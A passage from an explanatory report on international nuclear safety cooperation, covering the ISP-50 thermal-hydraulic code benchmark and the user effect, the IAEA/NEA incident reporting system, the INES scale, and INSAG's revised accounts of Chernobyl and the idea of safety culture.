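ISP-50 took just over three years, from its approval in December 2008 to the final report in February 2012. It used ATLAS, a test rig at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI). ATLAS represents the APR1400, a large Korean pressurised water reactor, at half the height and 1/288 of the volume, with electric heaters in place of fuel.

The APR1400 injects emergency water directly into the reactor vessel through four nozzles, whereas many pressurised water reactors inject it into the pipes leading to the vessel. ISP-50 simulated a break in one of the four injection lines. The opening was half the line's cross-section, about the largest break at which the core should stay covered under American utilities' design requirements. In the narrow gap between the vessel wall and the core, steam and water rushing up towards the break would meet emergency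 water coming down from the other nozzles. Modellers had very few measurements of this situation.

KAERI ran the test in July 2009. Choi, Baek and colleagues (2011) report in *OECD International Standard Problem ISP-50 on the ATLAS DVI Line Break Test* that it repeated a test from a year earlier and that the two sets of results agreed very well. This agreement made the measurements more credible. But KAERI also submitted its own prediction, which may not have been fully blind because of the earlier test.

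When the break opened, the pressure fell from 156 bar to about 82 bar and levelled off. Water had collected in the four U-shaped pipes between the steam generators and the pumps. These plugs of water, called loop seals, stop steam from reaching the break, and the trapped steam pushes down the water level in the core. After 190 seconds, the steam cleared two of the seals. At about the same time, the water level briefly fell low enough to expose part of the core, and the surface of the heaters reached about 315 °C, far below the 1200 °C limit for the cladding on real fuel rods. By 468 seconds, the pressure had dropped to about 40 bar, low enough for three tanks to start injecting emergency water.

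Thirteen organisations from nine countries submitted 17 blind calculations using seven codes. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *ATLAS Test, SB-DVI-09* (2012) compares them with the measurements for up to 86 quantities. The teams' predictions of when the tanks would start injecting ranged from 224 to 684 seconds, excluding one team whose simulated tanks behaved unrealistically. The spread came mainly from errors in predicting the pressure that triggers injection. Eight calculations showed one or two temperature peaks near the top of the core, at times ranging from about 200 to 1,400 seconds.

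KAERI presented the results at a workshop in May 2010. It then released 269 of the main measurements, along with temperatures from 264 points on the heaters, and teams from 11 countries submitted 16 new calculations. Most were better than the earlier ones. For example, Sweden's Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) had first calculated that the pressure would level off at a value about 10 bar above the measured one, but its new calculation matched the measured pressure closely.

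To measure the overall improvement, the organisers used a method that breaks a signal down into its frequencies. For each quantity, they added up the sizes of all the frequency components of the error (the calculated value minus the measured one) and divided the total by the same sum for the measurement:

AA = Σ |F(calculated − measured)| ÷ Σ |F(measured)|

A perfect calculation scores zero. The organisers combined the scores for 22 quantities, giving more weight to those most important for safety or measured most accurately. On average, the combined error fell by 19% for the first 24 seconds, 16% for the first 300 and 12% for the first 2,000, although the agency reports more than 20% for the longest period in its conclusions. The largest improvement by any team was 45%.

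Teams still had trouble calculating the peak temperature when they knew the measured value. KOPEC, a Korean plant design company, calculated a peak of nearly 600 °C, about 280 degrees too high, and several teams calculated no peak at all. The Korean utility research institute KEPRI had calculated the heater temperatures well in the blind phase. In the open phase, its calculations of pressure and core water level improved, but its peak temperature was about 50 degrees too high, so a change that corrects one quantity can evidently make another less accurate.

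Some of the errors came from the codes themselves. Most teams could not reproduce the hottest point, which was towards the side of the core, because they treated the core as one-dimensional. Most calculations also left a cold streak in the water below the injection nozzle, but in the test the cold water mixed quickly with the hot water around it. The NRC modelled the vessel in three dimensions. Its calculation was closer to the test on mixing, and matched the timing and size of the temperature peak near the top of the core very well.

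### ISP-46 and a whole severe accident

ISP-46 used the second Phébus FP test. *First lessons from OECD/CSNI ISP-46* (Clément and Haste, 2003) describes it as the first opportunity to test severe accident codes on a whole accident sequence. Thirty-three organisations submitted 68 calculations using 15 codes. The exercise was open because the test dated from 1996.

The teams had more difficulty with iodine chemistry in the containment than with other parts of the accident, as De Rosa (2005) reports in *Thematic network for a Phebus FPT1 international standard problem (THENPHEBISP)*. One reason is that a code must first calculate how much iodine leaves the fuel and how it travels through the cooling circuit, and errors in those steps carry over into the containment calculation. The codes also had trouble with iodine gas in the circuit and with organic iodine (compounds of iodine and carbon)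 in the containment's air. More careful users would probably not have helped much here, because researchers did not yet understand the chemistry well enough.

### The user effect

Teams that run the same code on the same test often get different answers, which specialists call the user effect. The effect was large in ISP-50. The table shows blind-phase predictions of when the tanks would start injecting, made by teams using the same code. The measured time was 468 seconds.

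| Code | Predicted start of injection, in seconds after the break |
|---|---|
| RELAP5/MOD3.3 | KOPEC 332, Korea Nuclear Fuel 379, University of Pisa 401, China Institute of Atomic Energy 456 |
| TRACE | KTH 224, NRC 388 |
| MARS-KS | KEPRI 433, KAERI 435 |
| APROS | Fortum 563, VTT 616 |
| KORSAR | Gidropress 616, 659 and 684 (three models) |

The four RELAP5 predictions spanned 124 seconds, and the two TRACE predictions differed by 164 seconds. The two MARS-KS teams' predictions were almost the same, but both teams were Korean and probably knew the rig better than most. The predictions from the Chinese institute and the University of Pisa were 55 seconds apart, even though both had received KAERI's ready-made RELAP5 model of the rig.

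Some users make mistakes in the input or misunderstand the test conditions, the code or the physics. In the blind phase of ISP-50, for instance, some teams entered the wrong heater power. But users also must make choices that have no single correct answer, such as how finely to divide the circuit. In the open phase, KTH divided the rig into 863 volumes, while the NRC, with the same code, used 94 and a separate three-dimensional model of the vessel.

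CSNI has studied the user effect since 1991. *Interaction of User and Models on System Code Predictions* describes an earlier European exercise in which six teams calculated one test on LOBI, a rig in Italy, to find out how their choices in building the model affected the results. The teams used five different codes, so it must have been hard to separate the users' influence from the codes'. CSNI later commissioned a report on remedies, *Good Practices for User Effect Reduction* (Ashley, El-Shanawany and colleagues, 1998), from specialists at a Belgian inspection body, the British and American regulators and the University of Pisa.

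The standard problems now include several remedies. The 2004 guide favors default settings, which leave users fewer choices. It also recommends that teams calculate the rig the way they would calculate a reactor, at least as a variation, so the exercise tests their normal practice. The guide encourages hosts to invite the codes' developers, who can explain the codes to new users and see where people go wrong.

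Training is another remedy. *The 'Code-User Effect' and the International Training Program in Support of Safety* (D'Auria, 2007) describes a seminar in Texas for 26 people from 12 countries, which ended with an examination. Only those who solved the assigned problems received a certificate. An examination can catch users who don't understand a code, but two competent users can still divide up a circuit differently. Although many of the teams in ISP-50 came from experienced institutes, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency concluded that the user effect was one of the major issues in using these codes.

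Modellers can also report a range of results instead of a single number, to show how uncertain their inputs are. The user effect appears in these ranges too. In PREMIUM, an NEA project on estimating this uncertainty, some methods gave results that depended strongly on who applied them. *Development of good practice guidance for quantification of thermal-hydraulic code model input* attributes this largely to a lack of clear guidance. A follow-up project, SAPIUM, began writing that guidance in 2017.

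### What the teams share and what they keep

Teams in a standard problem share the test description, the measurements and their results, but they don't have to share their codes. Each team submits its calculated values and a description of its model, so others can compare results without seeing the source code. Gidropress, which designs Russian reactors, could therefore take part in ISP-50 with two Russian codes and analyse a rig that represented a Korean competitor's plant. A Chinese institute also took part, although neither Russia nor China belonged to the NEA at the time.

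If a full description of the rig would reveal proprietary data, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lets the host supply the sensitive parts as a ready-made input file for the code. The file contains the numbers the code needs, such as volumes and flow resistances, but not the engineering drawings. The agency also restricts some CSNI documents to the committee's members, according to its online catalogue.

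Organisations outside the United States need a separate arrangement to use American codes such as TRACE, and American export controls can also apply. The NRC makes these arrangements through its Code Applications and Maintenance Program. *TRACE5 Assessment of 100% Direct Vessel Injection Line Break in ATLAS Facility* (Huh, Kang and colleagues, 2013), produced under an agreement in this programme, compares TRACE with another ATLAS test, in which the injection line broke completely. The agreement let Korean specialists use the code and gave the NRC a test of it on a rig the NRC did not have to build.

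Governments and companies have reasons to restrict the codes. A more accurate code lets a utility calculate its safety margins more precisely, and the ISP-50 organisers expected this to give operators more flexibility. Access to a code can also help a country develop its own, as when KAERI built MARS by combining two American codes, RELAP5 and COBRA-TF. But the restrictions have not kept American codes to close allies, since the Chinese institute used RELAP5 in ISP-50.

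### From a test rig to a power plant

A code that accurately predicts a test in a small rig may still be inaccurate for a full-size plant. The ATLAS rig is half as tall as the APR1400 reactor, and its designers scaled the flow speed by the square root of the height ratio, so water moves at 1/√2 of its speed in the plant. Because the water travels half the distance, it takes 1/√2 of the time, and the injection at 468 seconds in the test corresponds to about 660 seconds in the plant.

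Other features are harder to scale. The APR1400 produces nearly 4,000 megawatts of heat, which would correspond to almost 20 megawatts in ATLAS, but the heaters supplied only 1.6 megawatts at the start of the test. The main pumps were almost still, whereas in an operating plant they would run at full speed. The test therefore represented the period after shutdown better than the first few seconds of the accident.

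Small rigs also lose proportionally more heat through their walls, because they have more surface for their volume. In ATLAS, the main cooling circuit lost about 5% of the heaters' power this way before the break. Teams that included heat loss from the steam generators predicted the pressure there more accurately, but including it would make much less difference for a full-size plant. The guide encourages hosts to follow an exercise with a calculation of a full-size reactor, but the teams can then compare their codes only with one another.

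Teams can also improve their results by tuning. In ISP-50 many of them adjusted the discharge coefficient, a number that multiplies the calculated flow through the break, until the flow looked right. The organisers called this undesirable and asked for better flow models instead. A regulator reviewing a new plant, like the teams in the blind phase, has no measurements of the accident to tune to, so the blind results are the better guide to how far to trust a code and its users.

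Success in one exercise is weak evidence of success in the next. Over the first 2,000 seconds of ISP-50, the Chinese institute had the best blind score with RELAP5, and Gidropress had the worst with TECH-M-97. The organisers warned against concluding that RELAP5 was the better code, because the users had influenced the results so much. Recurring failures are more informative. Modellers had struggled with the flow through the break in earlier exercises, and they did so again in ISP-50 with different codes and a new kind of break.

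For this reason, CSNI also keeps validation matrices, tables that match the phenomena expected in an accident with the experiments that measured them. A developer can use a matrix to test a code against experiments on many rigs of different sizes, and to see which phenomena still lack good data. In 1996, CSNI published its matrix for tests of whole cooling circuits. The ISP-50 organisers suggested revisiting it to account for reactors that inject emergency water directly into the vessel.

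## The IAEA–NEA system for reporting incidents

Engineers also learn about accidents from failures at working plants, provided that those failures are reported. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. Its reactor came from Babcock & Wilcox (B&W), which also supplied Three Mile Island. Coolant escaped through the valve and the pressure fell, but the water level rose in the pressuriser, the tank that controls pressure in the cooling circuit. The operators mistakenly took the rising level as a sign that the circuit was full and cut back the emergency water injection. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they closed off the leak after about 20 minutes, so the incident had no serious consequences. Eighteen months later, the operators at Three Mile Island, whose reactor had been running close to full power, saw the same combination of readings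 and also cut back the injection.

The President's Commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident found that several people had seen the danger. Bert Dunn, a senior engineer at B&W, warned the company in February 1978 that operators needed more precise instructions about when they could stop the emergency injection. Managers passed the question around, and B&W had sent its customers no new instructions when the accident happened 13 months later. The commission concluded that acting on Dunn's warning could have prevented the accident. Relief valves had also stuck open nine times at B&W plants before the accident, but B&W neither told its customers about these failures nor stressed them in its training. The commission found that the NRC had also disregarded earlier warnings.

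Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* includes a first-person account by a viewer who recognised the stuck valve from a diagram on the television news that week and could not believe that staff at Three Mile Island had never heard about Davis-Besse.

Both plants were American and had the same vendor and regulator. The information was lost inside that company and that agency, so secrecy between states played no part. The commission recommended a systematic programme for finding patterns in abnormal events, in a passage that the Nuclear Institute reprints in its guide to good practice. It also wanted plant owners to receive clear summaries of lessons from other reactors.

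### From an NEA exchange to a joint system

The international system is probably slightly older than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, although it is often dated to the aftermath. According to the NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020), the NEA set up an exchange of information on safety-related events in 1978, and OECD countries formally approved it in 1981. The IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations* gives 1980 as the founding year. The accident may have hastened the formal approval.

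In 1983 the IAEA opened the system to all its member states with nuclear power programmes, and has run it jointly with the NEA since then. When the two agencies created their first comprehensive database in 1995, the IAEA took over handling and checking reports. The system was originally called the Incident Reporting System. In 2009 the agencies renamed it the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, but kept the abbreviation IRS. They wanted the name to cover the use of operating experience (what plants learn from events, failures and near misses in service) as well as incident reporting.

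The 2020 review counted 35 countries in the reporting system, and the IAEA counted 37 in 2022. The 35 included the United States, Russia, China, Iran, India and Pakistan, a far wider group than has ever shared reactor experiments through the NEA. Russia presumably remained in the system after the NEA suspended it, because it still belongs to the IAEA.

The IAEA also runs a reporting system for research reactors, which had 62 participating countries in 2022, and another for fuel-cycle facilities, which it manages jointly with the NEA. The fuel-cycle system dates from 1992 and has 41 members with more than 92% of the world's fuel-cycle facilities, but it had collected only 312 reports by the end of 2024, about ten a year (IAEA (2025)).

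### How a report reaches other countries

If a relief valve sticks open at a plant, domestic rules require the operator to tell its national regulator. Each participating country also has a national coordinator, usually at the regulator or at a technical organisation working for it, who decides whether the event would interest other countries. The guidelines call for reports on events that matter for safety or offer a lesson, and the agencies encourage countries to include near misses and recurring problems. A stuck valve that harmed nobody could therefore be reported, but only if the coordinator recognises its importance.

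If the news is urgent, the coordinator can send a short preliminary report within a month of the event. A main report follows. It describes the plant and the event, and assesses the direct causes, the consequences and the implications for safety. It also gives the corrective actions, the lessons and, if the investigators have finished their work, the root cause, often with photographs and diagrams. The report carries codes from a standard list, so that someone investigating relief valves, for instance, can find similar events at other plants. If more information becomes available, the coordinator can add a follow-up report. A series of events with a common problem can go into a single "generic" report. The IAEA's *IRS Guidelines* (2022) set out these rules in 70 pages.

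IAEA staff check the report and its coding, and registered users receive an e-mail when it appears in the database. Users may work for regulators, utilities, power plants, vendors, research institutes or technical universities, but each needs a password, which is granted based on what that person needs to know. A vendor might therefore be able to read about a competitor's faulty valve. The public, including people who live next to the plant, has no access.

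The receiving country then has to decide whether the same thing could happen there. In Germany, the technical organisation GRS checked for the regulator whether foreign lessons applied to German plants and drew up recommendations when they did, as GRS department head Michael Maqua told the IAEA. Japan's regulator uses the reports to plan its inspections and other safety work, according to Kataoka's *Operating Experience Feedback Activities in International Organizations*.

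The coordinators also meet once a year to discuss recent events and choose some for further study. Participants gave more than 20 presentations at the 2025 meeting near Paris, according to the NEA's *Discussing incident reporting systems* (2025). European regulators have a clearinghouse in Petten, the Netherlands, that uses the reports to study particular topics. Since 2019 the database has also held the NEA's collection of faults found while plants were being designed and built, which can help a regulator catch a defect before a new reactor starts.

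An incident in Sweden led to safety changes at American reactors as well as Swedish ones. In July 1992 a valve opened by mistake at the Barsebäck plant, and the jet of steam tore insulation off nearby pipes. The debris washed into the pool that supplied the emergency pumps and clogged the pumps' strainers within about an hour, far sooner than designers had assumed. In a real loss-of-coolant accident, this could have stopped the emergency cooling. Sweden kept its five oldest boiling water reactors shut until their owners had fixed the problem. The NRC later required owners of American boiling water reactors to address it, and they installed much larger strainers. Regulators then examined whether pressurised water reactors had the same problem. The Swedish regulator had also told foreign colleagues and the NEA about the problem directly, so the case is better evidence for exchange between regulators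 than for the database in particular.

### What the reviews of events find

Every few years the two agencies publish a review of recent incident reports. One edition covers 246 reports from 2015 to 2017. Of these, 153, or 62%, involved problems with human performance, such as poor communication, mistakes in operating equipment, or failure to follow procedures. The number of such reports had stayed at around 50 a year for a decade.

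A more specific finding is that a small error in a written maintenance procedure can be harmless for years, then start to cause failures when experienced workers retire. Those workers may rely less on the procedure and correct for the error without thinking, while less experienced workers follow it as written. A plant could easily miss this problem because the document has not changed.

The reviewers also found repeated faults in emergency diesel generators. Some came from the design and others from badly made replacement parts, especially for older models. One report described a practice that might have prevented several of these failures. The reviewers were also concerned about ageing components and poor supervision of contractors.

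These numbers cannot show which countries run their plants well. The NEA and IAEA warn that a rise or fall in reports does not indicate a change in safety, and they do not compare countries or reactor types. A country with many reports may have more problems, or it may be more willing to share them. Comparisons would also give a coordinator a reason to report less.

The 2024 reports showed much the same patterns, and the IAEA again found a need to learn from events involving human performance, equipment reliability, maintenance and management.

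### Falling numbers and repeated events

By the 2020 review, the database held more than 4,300 reports. Countries submitted an average of about 168 a year from 1981 to 1989, with a peak of 231 in 1985. From 2009 to 2018 the average was about 83. The IAEA's analysis of 2024 covered 65 reports, fewer than countries had submitted in any year from 1981 to 2018 except 2002. That was roughly one report for every six of the 415 power reactors operating worldwide at the end of 2024.

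The decline has several possible explanations. Plants may have fewer serious events than they did in the 1980s, and coordinators may have become more selective. Operators have also exchanged events through their own association since 1989, which may have made the intergovernmental system less important to them. But countries may be withholding events or not finding time to write them up, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the decline this explains.

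Countries have no specific duty to report any given event. The Convention on Nuclear Safety obliges its parties to collect and analyse operating experience and to share important lessons through existing channels, but it leaves them to judge what is important. Even a clear duty would not guarantee compliance. Thirteen parties did not submit the national report due for the 2026 review meeting, according to the convention's *Summary Report* (2026).

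Participation is also uneven. The system had 37 member countries in 2022, and people from 23 countries attended the coordinators' meeting in 2025. Late reporting is an older problem. In a review of events from 2005 to 2008, the IAEA urged national organisations to provide enough resources for timely reporting, and it repeated the request in almost the same words in the 2020 edition.

The most serious weakness may be that plants do not always act on the reports they receive. The 2020 review found that countries were still reporting events similar to ones from earlier years, which suggested to the reviewers that plants had not always carried out corrective actions effectively. The IAEA's visiting expert teams, which had completed 227 missions by the end of 2024, also continue to recommend better use of operating experience. A larger database would not necessarily help, because organizations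 can fail to act on lessons they already have, as B&W and the NRC did after Davis-Besse.

Repeat events are ambiguous evidence, however. When a plant's operators read a report and fix the fault in time, they have no event to report, so the database records the system's failures more reliably than its successes.

### The public severity scale

The two agencies also created the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) to inform the public about events. People sometimes confuse it with the reporting system. According to the IAEA, the agencies convened experts in 1989 to design the scale, drawing on scales already used in France and Japan. INES first covered events at nuclear power plants and now covers any event involving radioactive material, including during transport.

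INES has seven levels, from 1 for an anomaly to 7 for a major accident. Chernobyl and Fukushima are rated level 7, and Three Mile Island is rated level 5. Officials rate an event on three criteria: its effects on people and the environment, damage to the barriers inside the plant, and the loss of "defence in depth", the successive layers of protection against an accident (IAEA, 2009). The event receives the highest level it reaches on any of these criteria.

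The rating shows the public how serious an event was, but it doesn't include the cause or the remedy, which engineers need. Engineers can still learn something important from an event with a low rating. An incident without serious consequences, like the one at Davis-Besse, might attract little public attention but give other operators the warning they need.

### Confidential or public reports

The agencies argue that restricted access encourages openness among specialists, who can describe an incident and the plant's response in detail without writing for the general public. The argument has some force because reporting is voluntary. A coordinator who expects a report to appear in the newspapers, or in a lawsuit against the operator, can leave out the embarrassing parts or decide that the event is of no international interest. Reports may also contain diagrams of plant systems that a government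 might reasonably prefer not to publish.

American practice suggests that secrecy is not always necessary. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* lists plant owners' event reports among the agency's publicly released records. American plants continue to file these reports even though journalists, competitors and foreign regulators can read them. The agency also publishes notices about operating experience. According to the NRC's *Information Notices*, it expects companies to check whether each notice applies to them and to consider what to do.

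American law requires plants to report such events, though, and NRC inspectors may find out if a plant hides one. No international inspector has the same power over a state that keeps an event out of the database. The American example shows that public reporting can work under a strong national regulator, but it is weaker evidence that states would volunteer the same details to the world.

Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from looking up an old report and asking why a plant allowed the same failure to happen again. The pressure to act therefore has to come from the regulator and the operator, who may have neglected the lesson in the first place. The agencies and researchers can partly remedy this by publishing the lessons while the full reports stay restricted. Vital (2020), for example, surveyed the coded characteristics of 293 reports on light water reactors. The agencies' own reviews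 are written partly for readers outside the industry, but they appear late, and the public could not read about the lessons from 2015 until 2020.

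## The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group and the idea of safety culture

Incident reports help only if organisations act on them. After the Chernobyl accident, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the IAEA, began using the term "safety culture" for the attitudes and practices that lead an organisation to give safety proper attention. The idea spread easily among regulators and operators in many countries because adopting it did not require any state to build a facility or disclose data. However, outsiders could not easily tell whether an adopter had changed anything.

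The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) advises the IAEA's director general. It discusses safety problems common to many countries and tries to formulate shared principles. In 1986 it had twelve members and two associated experts, from both sides of the Cold War. Its chairman, Antti Vuorinen, was Finnish, and one of the associated experts, Armen Abagyan, was Soviet. The group had no laboratory and could not make a state hand over evidence.

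### The first account of Chernobyl

In August 1986, a Soviet delegation presented its findings in Vienna to more than 500 experts from 62 countries. INSAG wrote its own report the following week, with help from nine Soviet experts and eleven from other countries. The IAEA calls this an "agreed report".

The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, relied mainly on the Soviet material. It mentioned design weaknesses, including the slow shutdown system, but blamed the disaster mostly on "wilful violations" by the operators and found the root cause in the "human element". It concluded that plants needed a "nuclear safety culture" as well as formal procedures. The group also warned that a report written so quickly was unlikely to be right in every detail.

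The Soviet presentation made a good impression. Physics Today's *Soviets assess cause of Chernobyl accident* (1986) called it very frank, and the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported that the delegation's paper admitted some design faults. According to Nuclear Engineering International, nuclear professionals in other countries endorsed the emphasis on human error and stressed how much the RBMK, the Soviet reactor type at Chernobyl, differed from Western reactors. Both points reassured the Western industry, and this may have made it less likely to question the Soviet account.

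### The revised account

INSAG revised its explanation of the accident in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, after two Soviet committees produced new reports. Three facts about the reactor mattered most in the revision.

The first account had already mentioned that boiling could speed up the chain reaction. In an RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons and the water mainly absorbs them, so turning water into steam can increase the power. The design documents stated that this effect was negative, meaning that steam would reduce the power. Adding reactivity equal to β, the fraction of neutrons that are delayed, is enough for operators to lose control. Later calculations showed that, with partly used fuel, losing all the water would add 4 to 5 times that amount.

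The main new discovery concerned the design of the control rods. Most of them had a length of graphite attached below the part that absorbs neutrons. When operators withdrew such a rod completely, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came back down, the graphite displaced this water and sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core. An emergency shutdown could therefore briefly increase the power. The rods took 18 seconds to go in fully, and the operators had withdrawn nearly all of them just before the accident.

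The operators also had poor information about the rods. They were supposed to keep the equivalent of at least 15 in the core, but the computer that calculated this number was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result. They thought the limit was only for balancing power across the core, and did not know that having too few rods in place made the effect of steam much stronger.

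INSAG also withdrew several of its accusations against the operators:

| Action | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Running the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat | Violation | No rule against it |
| Running all eight main pumps | Violation, because the flow was too high | No rule against using eight, but some flows exceeded the limits |
| Disconnecting the emergency cooling | Violation | Permissible with the chief engineer's approval |
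| Blocking the automatic shutdown on loss of both turbines | Violation; this shutdown would have saved the reactor | Normal procedure at low power; the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| Leaving too few rods in the core | Violation | Violation, and more dangerous than INSAG had realised |

The group still thought the operators had acted badly, for example by running the test at 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700 and changing the procedure on the spot without approval. But the group now found a poor safety culture throughout the Soviet design, operating and regulatory organisations. Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the rod problem in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants and promised to correct it, but never did. Staff at Chernobyl also did not know what had caused a 1975 accident at a Leningrad reactor.

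Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, thought the revision did not go far enough. *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (Dyatlov, 1995) disputes, for example, that the high coolant flow caused boiling at the bottom of the core. Dyatlov had a personal stake, since a Soviet court had imprisoned him for his part in the accident, but he was right that the 1986 account was unfair to the operators. INSAG acknowledged that nobody knew for certain what had started the power surge.

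### What foreign experts could check

Foreign specialists could test the physics in the Soviet account. Using data released in Vienna, some calculated that steam alone would hardly have produced the surge the delegation described, and they suggested that the control rods had contributed. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect at a conference in 1987.

Outsiders could not check the plant's rules or history in the same way. For instance, INSAG based its claim about the 700-megawatt limit on what Soviet experts had said during the week it wrote its report. The correction depended on Soviet investigators, who published their findings only after the political situation had changed.

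Cooperation with a state that controls the evidence can still be useful, since foreigners might not have found the rod defect without the Soviet data. But the delegation's openness on some subjects was weak evidence that it was open about everything. INSAG could have separated the claims it had tested from those it had taken on trust, which would have included most of the accusations against the operators.

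### The definition and its three levels

By 1991 the term "safety culture" was popular but still vague. That year the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (INSAG-4) defined it as the "characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that ensure, "as an overriding priority", that safety issues get the attention "warranted by their significance".

INSAG-4 describes safety culture at three levels. At the policy level, governments give regulators enough money and independence, and companies state that safety can override production. Managers make clear who is responsible for what, train their staff and avoid basing rewards on output alone. They treat errors as a source of lessons, and discipline gross negligence without giving others a reason to hide mistakes. Individuals ask what could go wrong before they start a task, follow procedures carefully and tell others what they find.

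Attitudes are hard to observe, so the group looked for visible signs of them. An appendix lists about 140 questions, including what maintenance workers would do if they thought a step in a written procedure was a mistake, and whether someone's attitude to safety has ever decided a promotion. Other questions cover whether a country supports the IAEA's incident reporting system and which international standard problems its analysts have joined, so taking part in other forms of cooperation became a sign of good culture. INSAG expected every organisation to respond to the general principles with "But this is what we do already", and it did not want the questions used as a yes/no checklist.

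### Adoption by the IAEA and national regulators

The IAEA began offering visits by international teams to assess safety culture. Seven years after INSAG-4, the IAEA (1998) wrote that the definition was widely known but that practical guidance was still inadequate. Its later report, *INSAG 15*, tried to explain the concept in everyday language. The agency has since added a model that organisations can use to set goals and measure progress, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*.

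The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) investigators had reached a similar conclusion after Three Mile Island, when they wrote that the main deficiencies were in management, not hardware. The agency did not approve a general policy on safety culture until 7 March 2011, four days before the Fukushima accident. The *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) sets out an "expectation" that organisations will maintain a positive safety culture. The NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, said that the policy was not an enforceable regulation, according to The Day's *NRC to adopt safety culture policy*. The policy describes nine traits, including personal accountability, which were not meant for inspections, according to an NRC brochure.

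NRC inspectors nevertheless looked for related problems, as *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) describes. For example, an inspector who found a worker doing maintenance without an approved work order could attribute the fault to a wider weakness in how the plant controlled its work. Four findings with the same underlying cause within a year pointed to a pattern, and the NRC could raise a formal issue if it doubted that the plant was dealing with it.

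The idea also spread to other industries, with less agreement about what it meant. *What is safety culture?*, a guide from Britain's rail safety body, RSSB, notes that there is still no universal definition and lists "The way we do things around here" as one version.

### Surveys and plant performance

Morrow and colleagues, who worked for the NRC and the American industry's own safety institute, tested whether survey scores were related to how well plants performed. In the summer of 2010, they collected usable answers from 2,876 people at 63 of the 65 American nuclear sites, an average of 46 people per site. Respondents rated their agreement with statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a seven-point scale. The researchers kept 60 of the 110 statements and compared each site's average score with 11 measures of performance in 2010 and 2011.

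The table gives the correlations for six of these measures. A correlation of −1 would mean that performance problems always fell in exact proportion as the score rose, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. An asterisk marks statistically significant results.

| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety concerns that staff reported to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
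| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Unplanned loss of production | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Workplace accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Across all 11 measures and both years, 13 of the 22 correlations with the overall score were significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one. The relationship is therefore probably real but modest. The overall score and unplanned shutdowns shared 14% of their variation in 2010 and 7% in 2011 (the squares of their correlations). Some detailed results were also unstable. Sites whose staff rated their training highly had markedly fewer unplanned shutdowns in 2010 (a correlation of −0.46), but the relationship had almost disappeared a year later (−0.09).

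The study can't show that culture caused the difference. Some of the 2010 shutdowns happened before the survey and may have lowered staff's opinion of their plant. An old plant or a shortage of money could also produce both low scores and more faults. Several of the other measures counted inspection findings that inspectors had linked to culture, so their correlation with the survey scores partly compares staff's opinion of the culture with inspectors' opinion of it. No American reactor melted down in either year, so the results concern small problems, not severe accidents.

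Surveys also have trouble measuring culture. Nearly everyone in the American study agreed strongly that they were personally responsible for safety, and answers to that part of the survey were related to few of the outcomes. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power* reports that at one plant, a scale designed to measure safety culture could not distinguish groups that researchers expected to differ. A survey can still be useful if its scores do not predict outcomes. Carroll, in *Safety Culture as an Ongoing Process*, suggests using surveys to start discussions, and describes a plant department that used one to discuss what was wrong and how to change it.

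### Criticisms of the idea

Explanations based on safety culture can be circular. Investigators may infer from an accident that an organisation had a poor culture, then use the poor culture to explain the accident. INSAG-4 encourages this mistake by saying that a plant's long-term safety performance reflects its culture. Inquiries have blamed culture for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a refinery explosion in Texas and a mine explosion in West Virginia, but they rarely examine similar organisations that had no accident. The best way to avoid circularity is to measure culture first and performance afterwards. The American study did this with its 2011 data and found a weaker relationship between culture and performance than the inquiries suggest.

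Blaming a culture can also make it less clear who was at fault. At Chernobyl, one designer had promised to correct a known defect in the rods but had not done so. But the designer's failure does not explain why the regulator and the other plants also did not pursue the matter, and INSAG-7 named the specific faults as well as the culture. Soviet engineers could repair the reactors without waiting for attitudes to change. They added fixed absorbers to the RBMK cores to weaken the effect of steam, made the shutdown system faster and put the missing rod information in the control room.

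Fukushima poses a harder problem for the idea of safety culture because Japan had formally accepted it long before the 2011 accident. Japanese specialists were members of INSAG both when it introduced the term and when it defined it. Japan's parliamentary inquiry still identified weak safety culture as a contributing cause of the accident. Defenders can reply that Japan had adopted the words without the practice, which INSAG-4 had warned about. But if every accident shows that the country had not really adopted safety culture, no accident could count against the idea. The reply would be more convincing if assessors had identified the weakness before the tsunami.

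In the United States, Lochbaum (2014) objected in *NRC and Safety Culture* that the NRC praised safety culture without requiring it. The NRC's defenders could answer that a regulator can order a company to repair a valve but not to have a questioning attitude, and that a binding rule might mainly produce paperwork. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, acknowledges in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) that the agency has repeatedly stepped in to restore a good safety culture at plants, but also points to surveys in which many of the NRC's own employees feared reprisals.

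## The World Association of Nuclear Operators and peer review between plants

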